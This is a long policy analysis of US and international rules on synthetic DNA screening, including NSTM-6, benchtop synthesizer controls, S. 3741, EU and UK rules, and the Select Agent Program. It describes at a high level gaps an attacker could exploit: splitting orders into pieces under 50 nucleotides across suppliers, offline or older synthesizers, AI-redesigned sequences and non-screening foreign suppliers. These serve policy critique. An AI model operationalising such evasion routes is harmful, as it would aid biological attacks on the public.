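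Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomes the policy and thinks it will make DNA harder to misuse. But he says an attacker could still order many short pieces from several suppliers and join them together, and he finds some of the policy's key wording vague. His comments come from an article by Phie Jacobs in *Science*, which Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists and 王 (2026) retells in Chinese in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

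Gammack warns that AI could help somebody divide a dangerous design into parts that look harmless separately. Pieces under 50 nucleotides need no screening, and suppliers can't see what a customer has bought elsewhere, so even a supplier that checked every short piece would see only its own share of the design.

The new reports to the FBI help a little, because the authorities can now connect flagged orders that one buyer places with different suppliers. However, orders that no screener flags are not reported, and a buyer who divides an order carefully might never be flagged. A screener that works for many suppliers could compare their orders, but NTI's account of the policy mentions no requirement to do so.

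Monrad and colleagues call the policy "a big step" towards their goals for DNA security. They are working on ways to screen ever shorter fragments, and want better ways to combine signs of misuse from different parts of the supply chain and pass them to law enforcement. They fund this work, yet they admit that screening could one day be less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority.

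### Machines that have to refuse a job

A researcher who owns a benchtop synthesizer can make DNA without placing an order that a supplier might question. DNA Script's SYNTAX machine, for example, makes short single-stranded DNA within a few hours.

According to ASPR's summary, earlier federal advice only recommended screening by the manufacturers. The 2024 framework set rules for selling the machines. NSTM-6 also covers their use after the sale, requiring each machine to reject any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised.

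A researcher will enter a sequence, and the machine will not start until the screener approves it. Some laboratories may want to keep their machines offline, for instance to protect confidential designs. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Those conditions will need care, because an owner who can keep a machine offline indefinitely could avoid the check.

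NTI describes the rule as covering any job, so it isn't clear whether the 50-nucleotide threshold also applies to these machines. If it does, an owner could print short pieces without authorisation and join them later, and wouldn't need to spread the work across several suppliers.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rule applies only to new machines. Laboratories already have many older ones, which somebody could still misuse. According to 王, the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back, but doesn't require it. A laboratory with a working machine has little reason to exchange it for one that can reject its instructions, unless the manufacturer offers a very good price.

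The rule could still have a wide effect on future machines, because a manufacturer may find it cheaper to build the same controls into every machine than to maintain a separate version for federally funded buyers. DNA Script has signed up distributors for Latin America, South Korea and Japan, so its design decisions will affect laboratories that American funding rules mostly don't cover. But the policy would not stop a manufacturer from selling those laboratories an unrestricted version.

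Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their 2030 goals. As far as they can tell, no one works full-time on securing them.

### What a violation could cost

The policy ties compliance to federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the American government. That wording helps prosecutors because the Act punishes a falsehood only if it is material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. A university that accepted a grant on those terms would struggle to argue that its choice of DNA supplier was trivial.

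The government would also have to prove that the university acted knowingly, which includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a purchasing clerk's honest mistake wouldn't be enough.

Damages under the Act can reach three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Suppose a university claims $500,000 under a grant while knowing that its laboratory buys DNA from an uncertified supplier. Damages could reach $1.5 million if a court treated the whole payment as lost, but only $300 if it counted a single $100 gene. The university could reasonably argue for the smaller figure if the research was otherwise sound, so the cost of a typical case is hard to predict.

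The Act also covers anyone who causes someone else to submit a false claim. A supplier that lied about its screening to win university customers might therefore be liable, even if it had never received a federal grant. This is a considerable improvement on the 2024 framework, under which a supplier risked little by making a false attestation.

Private citizens who know about a fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. A laboratory technician or a supplier's former employee could bring such a case. But the Justice Department has made these cases somewhat harder to pursue, according to Jones Day's *Innovative Insights* (2026). Since 18 September, its lawyers have had to consider seeking dismissal of any case before declining to join it. They may also seek to dismiss any suit they consider meritless, even if the flaw isn't obvious from the complaint.

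The department also restored limits on its own use of nonbinding guidance in court. A condition written into a grant agreement binds the university directly, so these limits shouldn't protect a university that ignores the condition. The limits could matter if an agency gives an important detail, such as how often to check a supplier's status, only in a page of frequently asked questions.

Universities may fear the funding penalties more than a lawsuit. A violation can mean immediate loss of funding and up to five years without access to federal money, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Five years without federal grants would be a disaster for a large research university, and agencies will probably hesitate to impose that for one careless order. Still, the possibility gives administrators a strong reason to supervise what their laboratories buy.

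Esvelt expects the supervision under this policy to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers, the university staff who check that laboratories handle biological material safely.

### Three buyers

The table compares the university with a start-up that has only private funding and an individual who buys DNA for a home project. It assumes the policy is in full force.

| What the policy requires | University with a federal grant | Start-up with private money | Individual |
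|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier | Adherent Suppliers only | Any supplier | Any supplier willing to sell |
| Screening of an order of 50 nucleotides or more | A NIST-verified screener must check it | No requirement | No requirement |
| Customer check | The supplier must verify the buyer | No requirement | No requirement |
| Report of a flagged order | The screener reports it; the supplier reports unresolved concerns | No requirement | No requirement |
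| Record of the order | At least eight years | No requirement | No requirement |
| New benchtop synthesizer | Must refuse jobs without a screener's authorisation | Any machine | Any machine |
| Penalty for the buyer | False Claims Act liability, loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility | None | None |

All three buyers must still obey the separate federal rules on regulated pathogens and exports. Suppliers in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have also promised to screen gene orders from all customers.

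The start-up has to follow the policy if it wins a federal grant for life sciences research or does part of a university's federally funded project as a subrecipient. If it goes back to relying on investors' money, the duty presumably ends with the grant, even though its scientists may be doing the same experiments throughout.

It's less clear how much of a university's work the policy covers. The duty falls on grant recipients, and the recipient is normally the university, so a strict reading would include DNA that a professor buys with a private donation. Before the policy appeared, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) recommended applying the rules to whole organizations instead of individual projects. It argued that doing this and covering all federal research funding related to DNA synthesis would quickly spread screening through the market.

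Texas A&M University's *Guidance on Purchasing of Synthetic Nucleic Acids or Synthesis Equipment* (2025) applied the 2024 framework to all life sciences research, however it was funded, including research abroad that the university supported. This is sensible for administrators, who would otherwise have to check how each DNA order was funded. More universities will probably do the same now that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

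### Will suppliers screen everyone?

The policy may turn out to be broader than the table suggests, because suppliers that must screen for some customers might decide to screen for all of them. The White House evidently hopes they will, and asks agencies to implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", though NTI notes that there is no mechanism for enforcing this aim. Esvelt also hopes that companies will extend screening to every customer, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to obtain DNA for an attack.

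Whether a supplier does this will depend largely on who its customers are. Suppose a supplier with $10 million in yearly sales would have to spend $300,000 a year to meet the policy's conditions. If federally funded laboratories buy 40% of its DNA, refusing would put $4 million of sales at risk, so it complies. Once it has paid for a verified screener and a specialist to examine matches, it can screen private orders the same way at little extra cost. Doing so also means it doesn't have to ask every customer where the money comes from.

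If federally funded laboratories buy only 2% of the supplier's DNA, they bring in $200,000. The supplier would save money by giving up those laboratories and no longer screening any customers.

The policy will probably increase screening well beyond the orders it covers, because many suppliers fill both those orders and orders from private customers. It will do much less to stop a buyer who looks for a supplier that doesn't screen. Suppliers that sell only to private customers can avoid the expense of screening and use their lower costs and faster delivery to win more private business.

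The policy may even make such suppliers easier to find. A university has to know which companies are Adherent Suppliers before it can buy from them, and if the government publishes the full list, anyone can see who isn't on it. That would work against one of Monrad and colleagues' four goals for 2030, to keep attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

Screening may also spread abroad, although Gronvall objects that the policy takes effect only within the United States. Before the White House released the policy, Hopkins argued that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to American customers, even without an international agreement. This is plausible for large exporters because the American market is so large, but a supplier that sells only to neighbouring countries would not have this incentive.

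The policy therefore fails the coverage test. Its indirect effects could be large, but they depend on commercial decisions that the government can't enforce, and the people who most need to be stopped can buy from companies the policy doesn't cover.

### Other ways to make a dangerous organism

Gronvall objects more broadly that the policy focuses on synthetic DNA and leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen. Scientists can change an organism's DNA in many ways without making DNA from scratch.

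This limits what even perfect screening could achieve, but screening is still useful. Somebody who wants to modify a pathogen has to obtain it first, which can be difficult, and screening makes it harder to build the pathogen from purchased DNA instead. Gronvall herself considers screening necessary and calls it one tool among many. She would put more resources into vaccine research, hospital preparedness and other measures that help in any pandemic, whether natural or deliberate.

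NSTM-6 is a policy on buying synthetic DNA and RNA and the machines that make them, so it leaves out other routes and is not a complete plan for biosecurity. Monrad and colleagues' new programme on the bioscience supply chain will look at some of these routes, including plasmids, small rings of DNA that laboratories copy and exchange.

### NIST has until October 2027

The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王, so the last stage should arrive on about 11 October 2027. NIST has a long list of things to do by then:

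- write the standards for screening and for verifying screeners;
- produce and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them;
- verify the first screeners and begin red-teaming them and the suppliers;
- set the conditions for using benchtop machines offline;
- standardise how and when screeners and suppliers report flagged orders.

Many of these steps have to happen in order. NIST has to decide what a good screener should detect before it can verify one, a supplier needs a verified screener to qualify as an Adherent Supplier, and a university can't buy from an Adherent Supplier until one has qualified. If NIST finishes its standards in August 2027, about two months will remain for the other steps.

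Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he worries that NIST has to do a lot in a short time without knowing whether it will get the money. The policy doesn't provide that money, and it makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", so the agency could leave some of them undone without violating the policy. Whether the policy passes the verification test therefore depends on whether NIST gets the funding.

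NIST can build on its own research programme, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, which began before the White House issued the policy. The programme has developed benchmarks for what screening tools can detect. Hopkins described these benchmarks as "maturing" and recommended building enforceable rules on them. NIST can also draw on work by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), which brings together people from industry, universities and government. In its advice on replacing the 2024 framework, EBRC (2025) compared the strengths and weaknesses of different ways to assess screening.

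As of early December, neither NIST nor the White House appears to have announced a further step in carrying out the policy. The government's record of missed deadlines on DNA screening is more concerning than a month without an announcement, which isn't alarming in itself.

A central algorithm should make the rules easier to keep up to date, because NIST could respond to a new threat by changing one standard that every verified screener must meet. This could matter soon, since Monrad and colleagues think many current screening protocols may already need patches because of what AI agents can do. But a mistake in the shared standard could affect every screener at once, which makes NIST's red-teaming more important. The policy passes the upkeep test if NIST gets the money, because it puts a named body in charge and provides for a full review at least every four years.

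NSTM-6 is an executive policy, so a later administration could also revise or withdraw it without a vote in Congress. ARI warned in 2025 that such reversals could weaken suppliers' incentive to invest in screening, and urged Congress to write the funding requirement into law. The next president takes office in January 2029, about 15 months after the policy comes into full force. A supplier deciding in 2027 whether to pay for a verified screener can't be sure that its customers will still require one two years later.

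## Laws and bills that would bind every DNA supplier

*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. NSTM-6 does not cover much of this research, and only Congress or the states could require suppliers to screen DNA orders for that work too. In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump asked for a proposal for such a law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for mandatory screening, presents a Senate bill as a response to that request.

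Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 29 January 2026. Hopkins calls it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The bill would give the Department of Commerce one year to write binding rules.

### Who would have to screen

The duties apply to "covered providers", meaning people and companies that make and sell DNA or RNA to anyone in the United States, or that make and sell synthesis machines there. They apply regardless of the supplier's size or nationality, or the source of the buyer's money. A five-person start-up in Boston would have to comply, and so would a large manufacturer in Shenzhen with American customers.

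The definition has two gaps. It mentions resellers of machines but not resellers of DNA, although federal guidance has covered both since 2023. If a reseller buys a gene from a manufacturer to resell, the manufacturer must screen the order, but it may check only the reseller and never learn who the final customer is.

The other gap is that an American supplier that sells only to foreign customers is not a covered provider. An earlier proposal from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, would have included such a company. *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) applied to suppliers based in the United States as well as those that ship there. S. 3741 would cover a supplier with both American and foreign customers, and its text doesn't limit that supplier's screening to American orders, though the Commerce Department might.

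Even with these gaps, the bill passes the coverage test for nearly all DNA that Americans buy, which no existing American rule does.

### What suppliers would have to do

The bill would require suppliers to screen for every sequence of concern on a list that the Commerce Department maintains, and to verify that customers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate use. It sets no minimum length for an order, whereas NSTM-6 sets one at 50 nucleotides.

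It is also meant to catch buyers who split a dangerous order between suppliers. Suppliers must be able to send information about such orders to a central system, in a form that protects customers' privacy. The system could detect that the pieces fit together.

This goes further than anything NTI describes in NSTM-6, but a supplier must "include the ability" to send the information, which is not clearly a duty to send it. The system also receives only orders for "potential sequences of concern", so it may never receive pieces that look harmless separately.

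Several provisions would make the rules less burdensome. Suppliers could offer faster reviews to universities and other institutions with a good record. Commerce would exempt clearly harmless products from customer screening and advise suppliers who ask about an ambiguous order.

The bill's most surprising omission is that it doesn't require suppliers to keep records for any period. It also doesn't require them to report suspicious orders to the police. The June open letter called for record-keeping, and NSTM-6 requires both records and reports. Commerce might add these duties when it writes the rules, but a supplier could then argue in court that Congress never authorised them. Commerce would report to Congress every year on how many suppliers had passed their checks. As written, the bill does poorly on the disclosure test, because the authorities might never hear about an order that a supplier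 had correctly refused.

### Audits, test orders and fines

The bill would create a "conformity assessment system", a set of checks on whether suppliers follow the rules. It would work roughly like this:

1. NIST develops technical standards and tests how accurately different methods screen orders and customers.
2. Auditors examine whether a supplier has scrutinised its orders and customers properly.
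3. Testers try to get dangerous orders past the supplier at random intervals.
4. A supplier that fails has a grace period to fix the problem or show what it is doing about it.
5. If it doesn't, it can lose its approved status, and the attorney general can sue.

This would pass the verification test. Random test orders are particularly useful because suppliers can't prepare for them as they could for an announced audit. But the bill leaves important choices to Commerce, including whether officials or private firms carry out the audits, who pays the auditors and how long the grace period lasts.

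A court could order a supplier to stop violating the screening rules and make it pay up to $750,000, or up to $500,000 if the supplier is an individual. Both limits rise with inflation. The bill doesn't specify whether the limits apply to each unscreened order or to the whole case. Its clause on lawsuits also mistakenly refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that doesn't exist.

If the limit applies to the whole case, $750,000 is 0.25% of a year's revenue for a supplier with annual sales of $300 million, and nine months' revenue for one with annual sales of $1 million. The largest suppliers would probably worry more about losing their approved status, because anyone who receives federal funds would then have to buy elsewhere. Privately funded customers could apparently keep buying from the supplier until a court intervened. The bill passes the consequence test mainly because a court order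 is possible.

### Where the bills stand

S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. At the end of April it had one co-sponsor and no further action, according to the American Institute of Physics tracker *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). By November, its supporters at NTI were looking to the next Congress.

Representatives August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, introduced a House bill on 31 August, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The bill's official title refers to DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". This might mean that H.R. 10197 covers the exports that S. 3741 leaves out, but Congress often uses the phrase just to invoke its constitutional power over trade.

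A weaker bill, H.R. 3029, has got further and is the only screening bill to have passed a chamber of this Congress. It would have NIST develop standards and best practices for screening, but these would be voluntary, so the bill wouldn't require any supplier to screen. It reached the Senate on 21 July 2026 after passing the House, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025). The Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* shows that its supporters used a fast procedure for bills with broad support, which requires a two-thirds majority. A summary on the House Science Committee's website, *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, promotes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation".

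The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then dies. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and has to go back through committee. H.R. 3029 is already a second attempt. BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024) records that an earlier bill of the same name was introduced in July 2024 and died on 3 January 2025. Although H.R. 3029 is uncontroversial and imposes no binding duties, it didn't reach the Senate until July 2026, almost two years after the first bill was introduced.

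#### California's AB 1864

Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced AB 1864 in California on 11 February 2026. The bill concerns both DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis equipment. Hopkins lists it and a New York bill by Assemblymember Alex Bores as state proposals that would require screening.

Hopkins gives no outcome for AB 1864. California's legislature had until 31 August to pass it, and the governor had until 30 September to sign it. If it missed either deadline, Berman would need to introduce a new bill in the session that opens in December.

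S. 3741 has no clause overriding state law, so a supplier could have to follow both a federal and a California rule. Gammack, the DNA company chief executive who wants a single national standard, would presumably like Congress to add such a clause. Giving up state rules for a federal one would be a better trade here than in AI policy, provided the federal rule binds every supplier.

#### NTI's proposal for a merged bill

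NTI wants the sponsors and committee leaders to combine S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and hopes Congress will pass the result early in 2027. The merged bill would apply to every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop synthesizers, whether its customers are American or foreign. This would close both gaps in the Senate bill's definition.

Commerce would write the rules within a year and review them every two years, as in S. 3741. NIST would have authority to test and verify screeners, including against AI-designed sequences. A statute would also make NIST's work under NSTM-6 more secure, since a future president couldn't simply withdraw the statute.

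If Congress passed the merged bill in March 2027, the rules would be due in March 2028, about five months after NSTM-6 takes full effect. Commerce could issue them late, as the government has been late on DNA screening before.

### Rules in other countries

No country in Hopkins' comparison yet has a national law in force that makes all its suppliers screen. The European Union is closest.

| Place | Who has to screen | Checks and penalties | Status |
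|---|---|---|---|
| United States, under S. 3741 | Companies that make and sell DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to American buyers | Audits and random test orders; up to $750,000 for a company | In a Senate committee |
| European Union | All businesses that make or sell DNA or RNA in the EU | Audits by member states; up to 5% of worldwide revenue | Proposal; adoption likely in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | None | Guidance in place since October 2024 |
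| New Zealand | Suppliers, under rules that regulators would write | Left largely to the regulators | Stalled bill |
| China | Nobody, under national screening policy | None | No national screening policy |

The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. Under it, national authorities would audit suppliers, concentrating on the riskiest, and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. For a supplier with sales of $300 million, that is $15 million, or 20 times the American maximum for a company. The American maximum is higher only for suppliers with sales below $15 million.

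The percentage is a fairer way to set a fine, but leaving enforcement to 27 countries is risky. If one country audits its suppliers less carefully than the others, an attacker anywhere in the EU can order from a supplier there.

Under Britain's guidance, suppliers should screen sequences and customers and look harder at risky orders. Hopkins compares it to the American health department's 2023 advice, and notes that Britain has no equivalent of the American funding condition to back it up. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has published a cost-benefit analysis of mandatory screening for DNA pieces over 50 base pairs. AEI reports that the analysis found clear value for money under most reasonable assumptions.

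New Zealand put a screening requirement in its Gene Technology Bill, a much wider reform of the law on genetic modification. The governing coalition then failed to agree on the bill's provisions on genetically modified organisms, which are controversial for reasons that have little to do with DNA orders, and the screening requirement has stalled as a result. American sponsors can avoid this problem by keeping their bill narrow.

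#### How much of the industry is in China?

The Institute for Progress estimates that a third of the companies selling gene-length DNA, or about 65, are in China. This is a share of companies rather than sales, and it leaves out the many firms that make only short pieces, so China doesn't necessarily make a third of the world's synthetic DNA.

Hopkins counts both BGI and Tsingke Biotech among the Chinese suppliers that screen, but in January 2026 AEI found only one Chinese company that had attested to the American framework. Both findings can be right, because the consortium's protocol and the American framework were separate commitments. AEI adds that the US government has little idea what most Chinese suppliers do.

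### Could the American market spread screening?

Supporters hope an American law would also change what foreign suppliers do. A foreign supplier that wanted American customers would have to follow the law, and might then screen everyone else's orders too. Americans buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, but Hopkins estimates that the law could plausibly affect about half of the world's orders, even without a treaty.

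Researchers told AEI that American biotechnology companies increasingly buy cheap bulk DNA from China. AEI therefore expects that Chinese suppliers would either prove they screen properly or lose these customers. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* makes a similar case. American officials might struggle to audit a laboratory in Shenzhen, but they could test its screening by placing an order from an ordinary American address.

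Hopkins also recommends tying American rules to ISO 20688-2, an international standard for DNA synthesis that covers screening. A supplier could then earn one certificate that several countries accept, which would make screening more attractive to companies that export widely. Trade agreements could formalise this mutual acceptance.

#### Where the argument stops working

All of this depends on suppliers wanting American customers. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. But many are in low- and middle-income countries where no law requires screening, often because governments haven't considered the question.

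Suppose a buyer in such a country orders part of a viral genome from a local supplier that has never sold to an American. Neither American law nor the commercial pressure applies to the sale. If the buyer manages to build the virus and it spreads, it can still reach the United States.

American buyers could try the same supplier. Selling to them would make it a covered provider under S. 3741, but the attorney general would struggle to collect $750,000 from a company with no staff or property in the United States. Customs officers are also unlikely to notice a small tube of dried DNA in the post.

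*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the Common Mechanism, a free screening tool designed for suppliers anywhere, but concludes that suppliers outside the United States need further incentives to screen. Hopkins notes that mistrust between the United States and China can stop them from sharing information about suspicious customers, even when suppliers in both countries screen.

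An American law would probably change the market considerably but have less effect on a determined attacker with contacts abroad. It is still worth having, because many potential attackers lack those contacts, and each large supplier that starts screening leaves attackers fewer places to order DNA. Foreign suppliers that the law doesn't reach need to be covered by laws in their own countries.

### Can small suppliers afford it?

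The usual objection to a binding rule is that it would hurt small companies. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which supports S. 3741, points out that many leading American firms already meet the kind of standards the bill would require. The new costs would therefore fall mainly on suppliers that don't screen yet, and smaller suppliers have been the least consistent about screening.

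AEI gives the fullest reply, in a paper co-written with staff of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Besides the free screening tools, suppliers can buy "compliance in a box", which handles both sequence and customer screening. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists AEI interviewed said the biggest cost today is uncertainty about how much screening is enough. Suppliers don't know whether they are spending more than their competitors, and scientists don't know which documents will satisfy a supplier. A clear rule could therefore make screening cheaper for companies that already do it.

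AEI also suggests sharing the government's list of laboratories registered to work with dangerous pathogens, so that their orders could pass quickly. These orders should still be checked, because a registered laboratory can employ someone with bad intentions.

The British analysis estimated that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent. The benefits could be less than a third of that and still roughly equal the costs. But the estimate depends on how likely an engineered pandemic is and how much screening reduces the risk, and nobody can measure either well.

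The benefits also go to the public, while the supplier pays for the screening. The ratio of benefits to costs therefore supports mandatory screening, but it doesn't help a small company that can't afford a specialist. Shared reviewers or a government subsidy would help more. S. 3741 offers only technical assistance, which is probably not enough for the smallest firms. Exempting them would be worse, because an attacker could order from an exempt company.

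### Would the largest suppliers write the rules?

Some policymakers worry that large suppliers support regulation because it would keep out new competitors. AEI reports that about four companies (IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control a significant part of the bulk market. Dozens of smaller companies make specialised products, such as very long DNA.

AEI doubts that the four companies could use screening rules to protect themselves from competition. Economies of scale already keep most newcomers out of the bulk DNA market, so screening would do little more to deter them. In specialised DNA, the technical work is so expensive that screening is a relatively small share of operating costs. The four companies would also still compete with one another.

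This is fairly convincing about screening in general, but the details of a rule could still favour large companies. For example, Commerce could require every supplier to employ its own full-time reviewers, which would be much easier for Twist than for a start-up with six employees. S. 3741 would require Commerce to consult industry experts about the list of sequences, and large companies can spare more people for this. But they also have expertise, so excluding them would make the rules worse.

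Hopkins sensibly suggests clear NIST standards and more independent screening companies, so that small suppliers can buy screening instead of building their own. But it warns against requiring outside screening too early, because there may not yet be enough companies to provide it. AEI names only three established commercial ones, and forcing every supplier to use them could give those three the market power that people fear from the four.

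AEI would also let young companies submit "lightweight documentation" if they work closely with their customers. Lighter paperwork is reasonable, but these companies should still face the same test orders as everyone else, because a dangerous sequence is just as dangerous when it comes from a start-up.

### Can a law keep up with the technology?

Congress takes years to change a law, while AI tools for designing sequences improve within months. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) promises a "flexible and agile approach", and the bill does leave most technical details to Commerce, which must review its rules at least every two years. Between reviews, Commerce can provisionally add sequences to the list through a faster procedure, which might include software that scans new scientific papers for threats.

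This is better than putting the details in the statute, and in principle it passes the upkeep test. But agencies can fall behind too, as they did with the overdue guidance that Ram described in October. A two-year deadline helps only if Commerce has the staff to meet it, and S. 3741 provides no money.

Relying on a list is a harder problem. Hopkins, like Gammack, worries that AI will weaken list-based screening because AI can redesign a sequence to look unfamiliar but keep its dangerous function. S. 3741 requires suppliers to screen for sequences "included in the list", so they might have no legal duty to screen for a new design, even if it does the same harm as a listed toxin.

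The bill partly addresses this. It would direct NIST to research models that predict what a sequence does, and ways to judge whether a new sequence is dangerous. However, these models would only help Commerce update the list. Hopkins instead proposes standards for what a screening tool must detect, which NIST's benchmarks have begun to set. A supplier would then have to show that its tool catches disguised versions of a toxin, including unlisted ones. Congress could make this change by redefining the screening duty in a few lines, and a merged bill would be a good opportunity to do so.

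## Private laboratories and biological AI models

A biotechnology company that takes no federal money has no general duty to tell the United States government what research it does. Agencies see parts of its business, since it needs a permit to import infectious material and has to deal with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it sells medical tests. But if it experiments on a pathogen bought from an American supplier, whether any federal official knows depends mainly on the pathogen.

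### The Select Agent Program

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates anyone who possesses, uses or transfers certain pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. Congress required it after the anthrax letters of 2001, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it jointly with the Department of Agriculture. The program currently lists 63 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, ricin, and the pathogens that cause anthrax, smallpox and some diseases of livestock and crops. It reviews the list at least every two years.

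A company that wants to work with one of them goes through these steps:

1. It applies with details of its premises, the agents it wants, the work it plans and everyone who will have access.
2. The FBI checks the records of each of those people. Approval lasts three years.
3. Inspectors visit the site, and the company gets its certificate only once it meets all the requirements.
4. After that, it needs permission for every transfer of a listed agent, must report any theft, loss or release immediately, and must normally renew its registration at least every three years.

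The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 records 230 registered organisations, of which 17%, or about 39, were commercial companies. Nearly 9,000 people had approval to handle select agents, and the FBI's checks excluded 18 others that year. Inspectors made 196 visits.

The programme can suspend or revoke a registration, refer a laboratory for fines, or report possible crimes to the FBI. In 2024 it suspended or revoked no registrations, but it notified the FBI of 14 matters. Laboratories reported nine losses and 273 releases. A "release" includes a worker's exposure inside the laboratory, and none of the releases made anyone ill.

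Under the programme, officials know where the listed agents are, who has access to them and what experiments are under way, and they can stop the work. The programme easily passes the tests of disclosure, verification and consequence. No AI developer in the United States faces comparable oversight.

Its weakness is that it covers only what is on the list. HIV, dengue virus, the tuberculosis bacterium, malaria parasites and the ordinary virus that causes COVID-19 are not listed, so a private company can buy and study them without registering. A CalMatters (2023) commentary on private laboratories points out that even biosafety levels, which describe the precautions suited to each kind of pathogen, are recommendations that a laboratory may legally ignore.

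Putting every pathogen on the list would be a poor solution. One of the seven new registrations the programme approved in 2024 was for an application it had received in 2019. Most of the thousands of laboratories that use harmless or mildly harmful microbes could not wait that long or justify the expense. A lighter duty to report which pathogens they hold would suit these laboratories better, but no federal law imposes one.

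### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The White House had a chance to address private research when it rewrote the rules on dangerous biological research in 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces a 2024 policy and several older ones. Those policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens. The new one can apply to any biological agent, depending on what an experiment might do to it.

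It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and that could have significant negative consequences for society:

- making an agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of life's normal molecules;
- disrupting immunity or weakening a vaccine;
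- making an agent resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

It also bans federal money for life sciences research in "countries of concern", or with institutions or people of concern abroad.

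Research that merely could produce one of the seven outcomes counts as "potential" gain-of-function research and can still receive funding after review. The scientist in charge must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category, and an official at the institution certifies the application. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.

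That body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said that their work was *not* risky. This power is useful because a researcher could avoid review by making such a statement falsely. But the policy sets only a maximum, so the body could audit very few.

The penalties match those for buying DNA from the wrong supplier. A scientist who discovers during a project that it may qualify as dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

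A "substantial risk" of a given outcome rules out federal money, while the mere potential for it leads to a review. Two careful committees could easily disagree about which applies to the same experiment. A law firm's note on Mondaq calls the distinction critical and advises institutions to prepare procedures they can defend.

Some scientists object to the ban itself. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports their concern that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy partly addresses this by allowing faster reviews during a declared health emergency or when national security requires the work. Faster reviews help once an outbreak has begun, but scientists do much of the preparatory research years earlier, before any emergency is declared.

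#### How far it reaches private money

No federal agency may fund a laboratory to change an unlisted virus if the change carries a substantial risk of helping the virus infect a new species and its escape would have serious consequences.

If a private donor pays for the work at a university that receives federal life sciences grants, the university has to identify the work and report it once a year to its main federal funder of life sciences research. The policy "strongly encourages" the university to have procedures for stopping such research but doesn't clearly forbid it. The government treats the report as confidential business information where appropriate, so the public may never hear of it.

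If a company without federal funding does the same experiment, it doesn't have to report anything. The policy encourages it to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that not doing so may affect its eligibility for future federal grants and contracts. A start-up that hopes to win a government contract might take the warning seriously, but a company that relies on investors has little reason to.

The policy's title refers to stopping high-risk research, but the policy leaves a company free to do it with its own money, as long as the pathogen isn't a select agent. The government acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new statute, and says an interagency group will explore options for privately funded work.

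Funding agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. An earlier suspension of federally funded research of this kind continues until the new reviews are in place.

### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a building inspector in Reedley, a California farming town of 26,000 people, noticed a garden hose sticking out of the wall of a warehouse. The building was supposed to have been empty for more than a decade. She went in and found people in white coats, freezers full of vials and about 1,000 laboratory mice.

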